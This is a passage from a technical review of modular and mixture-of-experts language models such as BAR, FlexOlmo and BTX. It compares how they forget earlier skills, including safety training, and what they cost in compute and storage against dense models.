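2. The anchor and the four domain experts go into a single five-expert model. Where training has made the shared layers of the domain models differ, BAR averages them.
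3. The router trains on 5% of the fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain, while all the other weights stay frozen.

Within the first stage, the maths and code experts go through continued pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens, then SFT, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automatic check, such as running the code, decides whether an answer earns a reward. The tool-use and safety experts go through SFT only. The amount of freezing depends on the step:

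| Training step | Shared layers that can change |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | None |
| SFT | Embeddings and output layer |
| Reinforcement learning | All of them, including attention |

### Why the shared layers had to change

The problem is clearest in tool use, which relies on special tokens that mark the parts of a function call. These tokens were new to the model, so their entries in the embedding table and output layer carried no useful information. With those two layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a function-calling test, barely above the 19.6 scored by a model with no tool-use training. When both layers could change, the expert scored 46.4.

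Morrison and colleagues report that, for maths, reinforcement learning with all the shared layers frozen gave a completely flat reward curve. They suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which is stored largely in the feed-forward networks, while later training changes behaviour, which also depends on attention. This is plausible, but the flat curve comes from one domain, and their learning rate for reinforcement learning was very low ($6 \times 10^{-7}$). A higher rate might be needed when only the expert is being trained.

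The fourth premise, that the shared layers need not change, therefore seems to hold for training on raw text but not for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, at least when the only new weights are in the feed-forward networks. Once the shared layers change, old outputs are no longer guaranteed to stay the same, even if the anchor is frozen.

Averaging the shared layers did little damage. The maths expert scored 55.8 on maths by itself, and the merged model scored 56.2. Code went from 50.4 to 49.9, tool use from 46.4 to 45.6 and safety from 94.6 to 94.0. Averaging whole dense models that had been through the same continued pretraining produced a model that scored zero on MMLU. BAR avoids this because the large changes from continued pretraining stay inside the experts, which it never averages. Attention changes only during reinforcement learning, at less than a hundredth of the SFT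 learning rate, so its copies probably don't move far apart.

### What the model kept as it gained experts

Morrison and colleagues added experts to the merged model one at a time to see whether the experts interfere with one another. Each score below averages one to five benchmarks. The last row shows a dense model trained from the same starting point on the new domains one after another, without the continued pretraining.

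| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5 | 29.8 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| + maths expert | 28.5 | 32.0 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| + code expert | 28.4 | 30.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| + tool-use expert | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| + safety expert | 28.4 | 30.8 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
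| Dense, trained in sequence | 26.8 | 29.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |

The modular model kept its knowledge and reasoning, and adding the tool-use and safety experts barely changed its maths and code scores. This is good evidence that the experts can coexist. The dense model lost 1.7 points on knowledge and learned less in every new domain, though it also had much less training in maths and code.

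The maths average stayed stable while scores on GSM8K and MATH moved in opposite directions. As the model went from one domain expert to four, its score on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, rose from 75.8 to 80.8. Its score on MATH, which has competition problems, fell by about a fifth, from 40.0 to 31.6.

The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, almost exactly as much as in the dense model. Scores fell on both chat tests, from 77.8 to 66.0 on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions such as a word limit, and from 20.0 to 11.4 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The starting model had gone through reinforcement learning specifically to follow precise instructions, and BAR lost part of that skill.

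Adding the maths and code experts lowered the tool-use score from 25.3 to 19.9, before tool use got its own expert. The failed average of dense models, which could do almost nothing, still scored 19.7 on the same test, probably because some questions call for no function call and a broken model gets them right by accident. If 19.7 is the floor, the starting model was only 5.6 points above it and lost 5.4 of those points. This happened even though the anchor contained the old feed-forward weights the whole time.

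### Where the chat ability went

The chat loss happened before any merging. Each two-expert model, made of the anchor and one domain expert, scored between 38.1 and 42.5 on chat, compared with 48.9 for the starting model. The maths model scored 40.9 on chat after SFT and 42.5 after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the loss either.

SFT did most of the damage, and it would have done far more without replay. Morrison and colleagues mixed each domain's examples with the general instruction data that had trained the starting model. They also ran SFT for each expert without the general data:

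| Expert | Chat, domain data only | Chat, with general data | Own domain, domain data only | Own domain, with general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 15.7 | 40.9 | 33.6 | 41.9 |
| Code | 26.4 | 40.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Tool use | 21.9 | 39.3 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Safety | 19.8 | 38.1 | 96.9 | 94.6 |

Without general data, the maths expert's model lost two thirds of its chat score, and MMLU fell from 59.3 to 48.1. All eight models had the frozen anchor in every layer, so keeping an intact copy of the old feed-forward weights does very little by itself to prevent forgetting. Adding the general data barely lowered the experts' scores in their own domains, and it improved the maths expert's score. BAR therefore still depends on replay, and the replayed text is the starting model's own fine-tuning data, which many developers don't release.

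The same pattern appears when researchers merge dense models. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, copies trained on a single objective do worse than the original model on everything else, and averaging them always sacrifices one objective for another. One experiment averaged a copy trained to answer briefly with one trained to reason at length first. The lengths of the two kinds of answer moved together, so the merged model no longer had two distinct modes. Averaging copies trained on a mixture of both objectives kept the modes distinct across a wide range of ratios.

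Even with general data, BAR lost about ten points on chat. One possible reason is that the replayed data covers only the SFT part of the starting model's training. Replaying it would pull the model back towards how it behaved before reinforcement learning, undoing some of what it learned in that stage. If so, adding a short round of instruction-following reinforcement learning to each expert's training might help, but Morrison and colleagues report no such run. Another possible reason is that the new experts, which also contribute to chat text, start from weights that never had any instruction tuning. This is less likely, because the dense model trained in sequence started from the instruction-tuned weights and lost just as much.

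Tuning only the router recovered most of the lost ability in MoE-LPR and all of it on one group of tests in FlexOlmo. BAR's last stage also tunes only the router, using data from every domain, but chat performance stayed low. BAR's loss is therefore probably in the shared layers or the new experts rather than the routing.

### Replacing an expert

An isolated expert should also be replaceable. Morrison and colleagues tested this by replacing an older code expert in the merged model with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The code score rose by 16.5 points to 49.9, the chat score rose by 1.9, and no other category changed by more than half a point. Replacing a maths expert that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning raised the maths score by 13.0 points, while the other categories moved by at most 1.1.

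BAR's strongest result is that one domain expert can be replaced without retraining the others. In a dense model trained on all domains together, using better code data would normally mean retraining on every domain. Replacing an expert in BAR still requires averaging the shared layers again and retraining the router, but both steps take little compute. Upgrading the anchor, however, means retraining every domain expert, because they were all trained alongside it.

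### Experts trained without an anchor

Morrison and colleagues also compared BAR with BTX, which trains its experts as separate dense models. Their version of BTX used the same data and training steps for each domain.

| Ability | BAR | BTX |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Reasoning | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| Chat | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Maths | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Code | 49.9 | 32.1 |
| Tool use | 45.6 | 47.9 |
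| Safety | 94.0 | 93.9 |

BTX did better than BAR at maths and slightly better at tool use, but worse at knowledge and much worse at code. It also lost more of its old abilities. On PopQA, a test of facts about less famous people and things, the starting model scored 21.7, BAR 20.5 and BTX 13.6. Morrison and colleagues explain that BTX's experts have no shared layers to constrain them, so they can become stronger in their own domains, but they also diverge more and combine less well.

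This fits the FlexOlmo experiments, where training beside the anchor was the most important part of the method. But the comparison doesn't test the full BTX method, which trains the whole merged model, because only the router was trained after merging here. The paper also gives no scores for BTX's separate models, so we can't tell whether merging destroyed the code ability or the dense code model was weak to begin with.

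### The router needs nearly all the experts

BAR's best results come from running all five experts on every token. The router then only decides how much each one contributes. Morrison and colleagues also trained and tested the router with fewer active experts:

| Active experts | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall, BAR | Overall, BTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 | 86.5 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
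| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 | 91.9 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 | 93.3 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 94.5 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 |

The model performs nearly as well with four experts as with five. With three, it scores 19.5 on maths, below the starting model's 23.6, even though the maths expert is still present and its weights are unchanged.

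A maths problem shouldn't need four experts, since the separate maths model scored 55.8 with only two, the anchor and the maths expert. The merged model scored 23.4 when limited to two experts, so its router must usually be leaving out the one expert that the problem needs. The averaged shared layers can't be the cause, because the merged model scores 56.2 with the same layers when every expert runs. BTX's maths score also jumps from 31.7 with three experts to 59.0 with four, which suggests that the cause is the router training that both methods share. Tool use and safety scores mostly hold up with two experts, perhaps because the router is trained on fine-tuning examples and the tool-use and safety experts learned from fine-tuning alone.

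Morrison and colleagues suggest splitting each expert into smaller ones to give the router finer choices. That might reduce compute, but it doesn't explain why the router currently picks the wrong experts. BAR gets good results by using every expert on every input, so old text never passes through the model as it did before, which may be another reason chat performance fell.

### Does isolation protect safety training?

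Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety in particular. In an ordinary pipeline, a dense model learns to refuse harmful requests during SFT and then goes through reinforcement learning on maths and code. Because there is usually no automatic check for good refusals, safety gets no reinforcement learning of its own, and the later stages can weaken it. A safety expert with its own pipeline never goes through those stages. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), a post from Ai2, where BAR was developed, claims more broadly that changing one behaviour in a standard pipeline tends to break others.

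BAR's safety score was 94.0, compared with 93.1 for the dense model trained in sequence and 92.8 for a dense model retrained on all the fine-tuning data. These gaps are small, and the score is an average of five tests. Four reward refusing harmful requests, while the fifth, part of WildJailbreak, rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious, so refusing more often can raise some of the scores and lower another.

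| Model | HarmBench | TrustLLM | WildGuard | DAN | Harmless requests (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.8 | 21.8 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 100.0 |
| BAR | 90.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Dense, trained in sequence | 87.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Dense, retrained | 87.5 | 86.0 | 99.6 | 92.3 | 98.8 |

BAR beat the sequential dense model on two tests, lost on two and tied on one. The retrained model refused fewer harmful requests than BAR but answered nearly all the harmless ones, while BAR's score on harmless requests fell by 12 points. Whether this makes BAR safer depends on how much weight one gives to needless refusals.

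The comparison would be most informative if the dense model had learned safety first and then gone through reinforcement learning on maths and code, but Morrison and colleagues say only that its training was sequential. Their step-by-step experiment added the safety expert last, so it didn't test whether safety survives later additions. Their replacement experiment comes closer to testing this. Adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert changed the merged model's safety score from 92.9 to 94.0, even though that stage altered the shared layers.

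Separate training seems to keep safety steady, but it is less clear that reinforcement learning would have damaged safety without it. In the separate experts, reinforcement learning raised the maths model's safety score from 72.7 to 75.4 and lowered the code model's from 77.3 to 75.3. SFT on maths data alone was more harmful, lowering the safety score from the starting model's 51.3 to 43.2.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between the two kinds of training in dense models. It compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code, using five sets of unsafe requests and a classifier that judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and rose by 25 percentage points after SFT on worked reasoning examples.

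The average makes reinforcement learning look a little safer than it is. Some of the fall in harmful answers came from a maths model that had little safety training and gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest set of requests before reinforcement learning. The safest starting model, an instruction-tuned one with 32 billion weights, got worse on that set, from 9.9% to 15.7%. Reinforcement learning was still much safer than SFT, since two models that others had made from the same starting model by SFT reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

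Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that reinforcement learning can leave safety unchanged. It assumes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. If $r$ is one kind of answer to a prompt and $g(r)$ is the chance that such an answer earns the reward, the best possible model gives it the probability

$$p_{new}(r) = \frac{p_{old}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} p_{old}(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}$$

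Suppose 10% of the original model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the formula multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so 10% are still unsafe after training. But the proof handles each prompt separately, as if training on a maths problem had no effect on the answer to a harmful request. Forgetting happens because the same weights serve both prompts, so the proof leaves out the main risk, and the experiments are better evidence.

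Sparse models do not necessarily resist forgetting better than dense ones. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* that even fine-tuning on harmless data can change how a sparse model routes harmful requests and make it answer more of them.

### Sequential reinforcement learning and other skills

The evidence that later training stages damage skills learned in earlier ones is better for skills other than safety. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on maths, then on searching for facts, then on handling customer requests in online shops, and finally on following instructions. The table gives one test for each skill.

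| After training on | Maths | Search | Online shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Maths | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Online shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The model's BWT over the four stages is about −10.6. Nearly all the damage came in the shop stage, which wiped out the gains in maths and search. That stage began with SFT to teach the format of tool calls, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the damage. The final stage used only reinforcement learning and raised the search score from 14.6 to 33.5 without any training on search. MMLU fell from 79.2 to 67.3 in the shop stage and then rose to 79.5. Much of the loss must therefore have been a change in how the model answered, which further training could undo.

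Wang and colleagues also examined where in an answer the model changes, by having each later version predict text that the model had written after the maths stage. Where the maths version had been confident about the next token, later versions nearly always still ranked that token first. Most of the change happened at the few points where the maths version had been uncertain. A long solution has several such points, and a wrong choice at one of them can make the rest wrong.

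Other results on reinforcement learning are mixed. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a second domain typically lowers performance on the first, and that training on the first can also make the second harder to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained on their own answers learned a coding task with little loss on other tasks, while models trained with SFT on a teacher's answers forgot more.

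Keeping domains apart doesn't prevent forgetting within a domain. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines this in reinforcement learning on a single fixed set of questions. The cause is how this kind of training assigns credit. BAR's recipe, for example, samples eight answers to each question and reinforces the ones that do better than the others. If all eight are right, the question contributes no learning signal. Nothing then reinforces the model's correct answers to questions it has mastered, and it can drift until it gets them wrong again. Replaying its earlier successes reduced the problem, so even an isolated maths expert may need replay of its own domain.

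### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

No independent replication of BAR seems to have appeared, and its results come from one starting model and four domains. To address the same problem, several developers of large models also train a specialist for each domain, but then teach a single model to imitate them all, so the final model has no extra experts to store or route between.

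Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, give the fullest comparison. The name stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which works as follows:

1. One model goes through SFT on a broad mixture of data.
2. Copies of it go through reinforcement learning separately, one for each domain.
3. The original SFT model, now the student, writes answers to prompts from every domain. For each answer, the specialist in that domain computes its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the student towards them.

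The loss at each token is a KL divergence with the student's probabilities first:

$$\sum_{v} p_{student}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{student}(v)}{p_{specialist}(v)}$$

This penalises the student most for assigning high probability to tokens that the specialist assigns low probability. The method still requires matching each prompt to a domain, but only during training.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the SFT model the combined model achieved, averaged over the three domains. A score of 0 matches the SFT model and 1 matches the specialists.

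| Method | Maths (AIME 2025) | Instructions (IFBench) | Software (SWE-bench Verified) | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist in each domain | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Specialists' weights averaged | 47.8 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 48.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
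| Specialists' weight changes added | 49.4 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

The sequential model learned instructions first, then maths, then software. After the two later rounds of reinforcement learning, it still had 98% of the specialist's improvement in instruction following. In maths it had 57%, and its maths performance fell during the software stage. Later reinforcement learning therefore damages some earlier skills and leaves others almost intact, even when every weight in a sparse model can change. MOPD's lead over joint training on all domains is modest, and the tests cover only the three trained domains, so they would not reveal a loss of general knowledge or safety.

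*GLM-5* (2026) reports cumulative losses of earlier abilities over successive rounds of reinforcement learning, and adds a final round of distillation from earlier versions of the model to recover them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that ordering the training stages carefully reduces forgetting substantially but does not eliminate it. It also distills from earlier checkpoints, using the strongest one for each kind of test. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains separate experts from one shared SFT model and distills them into a generalist. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for declining to answer when unsure, and distilling them into one model.

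Distillation still allows domains to be trained in parallel, and the final model is no larger than the original. But it loses BAR's simplest operation, replacing one expert and retraining only the router. Adding a better maths specialist requires another round of distillation, with the other specialists present to prevent forgetting.

Wang and colleagues propose a compromise. They found that SFT changes a model's weights broadly, while reinforcement learning makes smaller, more local changes. Their method first uses SFT to train the shared model on all the domains together, using successful examples collected from specialists. It then uses reinforcement learning to train separate LoRA experts for each domain, and a router combines them. Unlike BAR's experts, LoRA experts can adjust attention as well as the feed-forward networks. Wang and colleagues report that their method substantially reduced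 forgetting. However, the first step needs examples from every domain in one place, so it wouldn't suit organisations that can't pool their data.

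## What a fair comparison with a dense model must hold equal

Modular and dense models in the same experiment usually differ in size, training, or both. *Group then Scale* (2025), for example, added four languages to models that already knew 18. Perplexity on the old languages rose by 2.0 for a dense model and by 0.7 for one with language-specific experts. Separating the experts could explain that gap, but so could extra weights or computation.

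A comparison can hold four things equal:

1. Total parameters, which set how much memory a model needs and, roughly, how much it can learn.
2. Compute per token, which sets how fast and how cheaply it runs.
3. Training compute, which is the computation per token times the number of tokens. A model that does less work per token can train on more text for the same budget.
4. Access to old data, including replayed text, domain labels and the original pretraining checkpoint.

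A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so no single dense model can match a sparse one on both compute and storage. If a sparse model stores 4 billion weights and uses 700 million per token, a dense model with equal compute has 700 million weights and one with equal storage has 4 billion. The larger dense model does almost six times as much work per token. A thorough study would include both dense models.

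### Storage and compute per token

Gururangan and colleagues matched DEMix and the dense model on computation per training update. The table gives average perplexity on the eight training domains. In the last column, DEMix runs all eight experts, so it loses its advantage in compute per token.

| Dense weights | DEMix, stored weights | Dense | Dense, equal data per domain | Dense, told the domain | DEMix, told the domain | DEMix, all experts |
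|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 512 million | 20.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 350 million | 1.8 billion | 16.5 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| 760 million | 3.8 billion | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

With equal compute and a known domain, DEMix does better than the dense model at the smaller sizes and ties with it at the largest, where both score 13.8. This comparison slightly favors DEMix, because its experts all saw the same amount of text, while the plain dense model saw far more Reddit than anything else. A dense model trained on equal amounts from each domain scored 13.6. Adding a token that named the source in front of each text brought the dense model to 13.4, which matches DEMix running all its experts, with less than a fifth of the stored weights. On the eight domains that neither model had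 trained on, the balanced dense model scored 17.1 and DEMix 17.0.

The dense model is clearly better when the two are compared by storage. DEMix with 1.8 billion stored weights scored 15.5 when told the domain, while the dense model with 1.3 billion scored a better 13.8. But that dense model did seven times as much computation per update, so this comparison isn't fair to DEMix either.

Shen and colleagues compared ModuleFormer with two families of dense models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, trained on the same corpus. Latency is the time each model took to process the same batch of text. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the last column is perplexity on Wikipedia text.

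| Model | Stored weights | Used per token | Latency (ms) | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 410 million | 554 | 33.7 | 6.4 | 20.1 |
| ModuleFormer | 4 billion | 350 million | 497 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| ModuleFormer | 4 billion | 700 million | 863 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| ModuleFormer | 8 billion | 700 million | 939 | 43.3 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
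| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 1,737 | 42.7 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion | 2,111 | 45.3 | 19.0 | 12.7 |

At roughly equal compute, the modular model is far better than the dense one (the first two rows). The modular model needs about 50% more stored weights than GPT-Neo to match its overall quality, but it runs twice as fast. It uses a quarter as many weights per token, so counting active weights overstates the speedup. Pythia 2.8B beats the 4-billion-weight modular model on most tests, but Shen and colleagues ran their forgetting experiments only against GPT-Neo, the weaker of the two dense models.

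The ModuleFormer experiments did not include training a dense model with 4 billion weights. The paper acknowledges that ModuleFormer needs more weights than a dense model for the same performance, and attributes this to the difficulty of training a router that makes all-or-nothing choices. The extra stored weights are still useful, since the 8-billion version scores higher on every test in the table than the larger 4-billion version while using no more weights per token.

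The merged models need more compute and memory to run than the dense models they were compared with. Shi and colleagues also built a three-expert version of FlexOlmo on a stronger public model, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens, and compared it with OLMo-2 7B, a dense model that continued from the same checkpoint with equivalent training compute. The modular model scored 52.8 on average and the dense one 49.8. About 60% of that lead came from maths and code, the two domains with their own experts. But the modular model takes 2.5 times as much compute per token and stores about 16 billion weights instead of 7 billion. The 16 billion is estimated from the larger FlexOlmo, whose 37 billion total and 20 billion active weights imply about 4.3 billion per expert and 2.7 billion in the shared layers.

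BAR uses the same 7-billion-weight architecture, so its five-expert model stores about 24 billion weights. It needs all of them for every token to reach its best score of 49.1. The strongest dense model that Morrison and colleagues trained without repeating continued pretraining scored 47.8 with 7 billion weights. When BAR runs one expert per token, it uses about as much compute as a dense model and scores slightly below the model it started from. It scores higher than the retrained dense model only when it runs at least four experts per token, which takes about three times the compute.

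### Training compute

Shi and colleagues also compared FlexOlmo with a mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data, the usual way to build such a model. Joint training takes about twice as much compute per token as their method, so they trained the joint model once with the same compute and half the data, and once with the same data and twice the compute. They made this comparison in their smaller test, which had three new experts.

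| Model | GEN5 | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 58.8 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | 58.6 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 59.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute | 53.8 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the compute | 60.2 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

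At equal compute, FlexOlmo leads by 1.5 points, or by 0.4 without router tuning. In a test this small, a gap of about a point could be chance. The difference is larger on GEN5, where FlexOlmo lost almost nothing and the joint model with the smaller budget lost five points, even though its training mix included general web text.

With twice the compute, joint training does 3.7 points better. An organisation that can pool its data and has the compute for the longer run should therefore probably train jointly. Hospitals or banks that can't share their records can't train this way.

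Morrison and colleagues retrained their dense model on all four domains at once, in two ways. One version went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only. The other also repeated continued pretraining, which requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the earlier data.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Chat | Tool use | Safety | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
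| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Dense, no continued pretraining | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| Dense, with continued pretraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 27.0 | 31.8 |

BAR's lead over the first dense model comes from maths and code, the two domains where BAR's experts, but not the dense model, had continued pretraining. On the other five categories, the dense model averages 48.4 and BAR 47.5. When the dense model also gets continued pretraining, it catches up with BAR in maths, scores nearly ten points higher in code and leads by 1.4 points overall.

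The retrained dense models also kept more chat ability, the skill BAR lost most of. BAR did better than the fully retrained model on safety and knowledge, so neither design is better at preserving everything.

### The cost of adding domains one at a time

Retraining is expensive mainly because domains arrive at different times. Let training on one domain cost one unit. A developer who retrains on everything each time a new domain arrives pays one unit for the first domain, two for the second and so on. For $k$ domains the total is

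$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

Each separate expert takes one unit of compute to train, so $k$ experts take $k$ units. Four domains therefore take 10 units with retraining and 4 with experts, and ten domains take 55 and 10. If all the data are available at the start, a single joint run also takes $k$ units, so separate experts save no compute.

The real saving is somewhat smaller because BAR trains each expert beside a frozen anchor, which Morrison and colleagues say takes moderately more compute than training a dense model. If compute is proportional to the weights in use, about 11.3 billion instead of 7 billion, each expert takes 1.6 units and four take 6.4. Experts then start to save compute, compared with retraining, only at the third domain.

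The router also needs retraining after every addition, on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all the domains so far. If that takes 0.05 units per domain, four domains add 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 0.5 units. This is little compute, but it also grows quadratically, and each token in router training has to pass through every expert. Twenty domains would add at least 10 units to the 20 for the experts.

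A developer could also update a dense model without full retraining, by training it on each new domain together with an equal amount of old text. That takes two units per domain, or eight for four domains, and the total grows linearly, as it does for BAR's expert training. If 1% of old text is enough, as Bethune and colleagues found in their small runs, each domain takes barely more than one unit.

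A modular model takes less training but grows with every domain. By the estimate above, BAR's design stores about 24 billion weights after four domains and 50 billion after ten, while the dense model stays at 7 billion. In the *FlexMoRE* experiments, compression shrank a merged model by about two thirds without lowering its average score.

The extra experts also use compute on every token the model processes. As a rough illustration, suppose that one unit is 50 billion training tokens and that training takes two to three times as much compute per token as running the model. Saving six units then frees enough compute to run a 7-billion-weight model on 600 to 900 billion tokens. BAR's five-expert model takes about 3.5 times as much compute per token to run, so it uses up the saving after processing roughly 250 to 370 billion tokens. An internal tool with few users may never process that many,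 but a popular chatbot would.

### Access to old data

How much a dense model forgets can depend entirely on which data it has during training. In *Mixture of Modular Experts*, Al-Maamari, Ben Amor and Granitzer (2024) distilled a multilingual model with 340 million weights into smaller ones. One small model learned English, French, German and Python code in sequence. By the end, its loss had risen by 12% on English, 31% on French and 38% on German. A single model that learned all four together forgot nothing, and neither did four separate models that each learned one.

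The two zeros are almost guaranteed, because the separate models never change after learning their language, and a model that sees all four languages throughout has no earlier stage to forget. The experiment shows that the dense model's problem was the order of the data, not its architecture. The separate models avoided forgetting without keeping the old data, but this required storing four models instead of one. Routing was also easy, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies recognised the language 99.95% of the time. Telling medical papers from medical news would be much harder.

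Many modular methods have been tested against dense models trained with no old data and no other protection against forgetting, or only against small add-ons such as LoRA. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) compares its modular method, SETA, only with methods that train a small number of weights, because methods that update every weight needed more GPU memory than the researchers had.

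LoRA can be a very weak baseline. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, with 1,000 examples each. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on six general tests. They then tried adding either a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, or a weaker penalty combined with one passage of ordinary web text for every training example.

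| Model size | General score before | Loss, plain LoRA | Loss, KL penalty | Loss, weaker penalty and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Average gain on the new task | | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The combination cut the average loss from 15.4 points to 2.8, and the model learned the new tasks just as well. With LoRA, the penalty doesn't require storing a second copy of the model, because switching off the small added matrices gives back the original. The web text did not come from Qwen's pretraining data, but it reduced the average loss to 5.4 points even without the penalty, unlike the substitute text in the Verilog experiment, which did not help on its own. A modular method that beats plain LoRA in this setting could still be worse than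 LoRA with a few lines of extra code.

### Whether larger dense models forget less

Modular models usually store more weights than the dense models they are compared with, so part of their advantage could come from size. The evidence on whether size reduces forgetting is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the kind of training.

Larger dense models seem to forget less during continued pretraining. Bethune and colleagues found this across 1,500 runs, and Harmon and colleagues saw a marginal benefit in released models. The formula from Bethune and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much size could matter in the comparison by Thérien and colleagues, where the sparse models stored about 3.5 times as many weights as the dense one. With the exponent for scientific papers, 0.74, a dense model 3.5 times larger would forget about 60% less. The sparse models forgot about 10% less without replay,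 and up to 44% less with it. If the formula held, a dense model with the same total size would have forgotten less than the sparse ones. The formula comes from much shorter runs, however, so this prediction still needs to be tested by experiment.

ModuleFormer stored only about 1.5 times as many weights as GPT-Neo. The same formula gives about 25% less forgetting for a difference of that size, whereas the measured loss in English was 77% smaller. Size alone probably doesn't explain that result, but the learning rate and the unusual attention might.

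Results differ on how model size affects forgetting when models are fine-tuned on examples. Harmon and colleagues report that larger models forget less after instruction tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions and found the same trade-off between the new skill and the old ones at every size. Riemer and colleagues found that larger models forgot more, both in points and as a share of their starting score. After plain LoRA training, their 14-billion-weight model scored about 47 on the general tests, below the 1.5-billion-weight model before fine-tuning. They chose the learning rate from early runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for all four sizes, and it may have been too high for the larger models.

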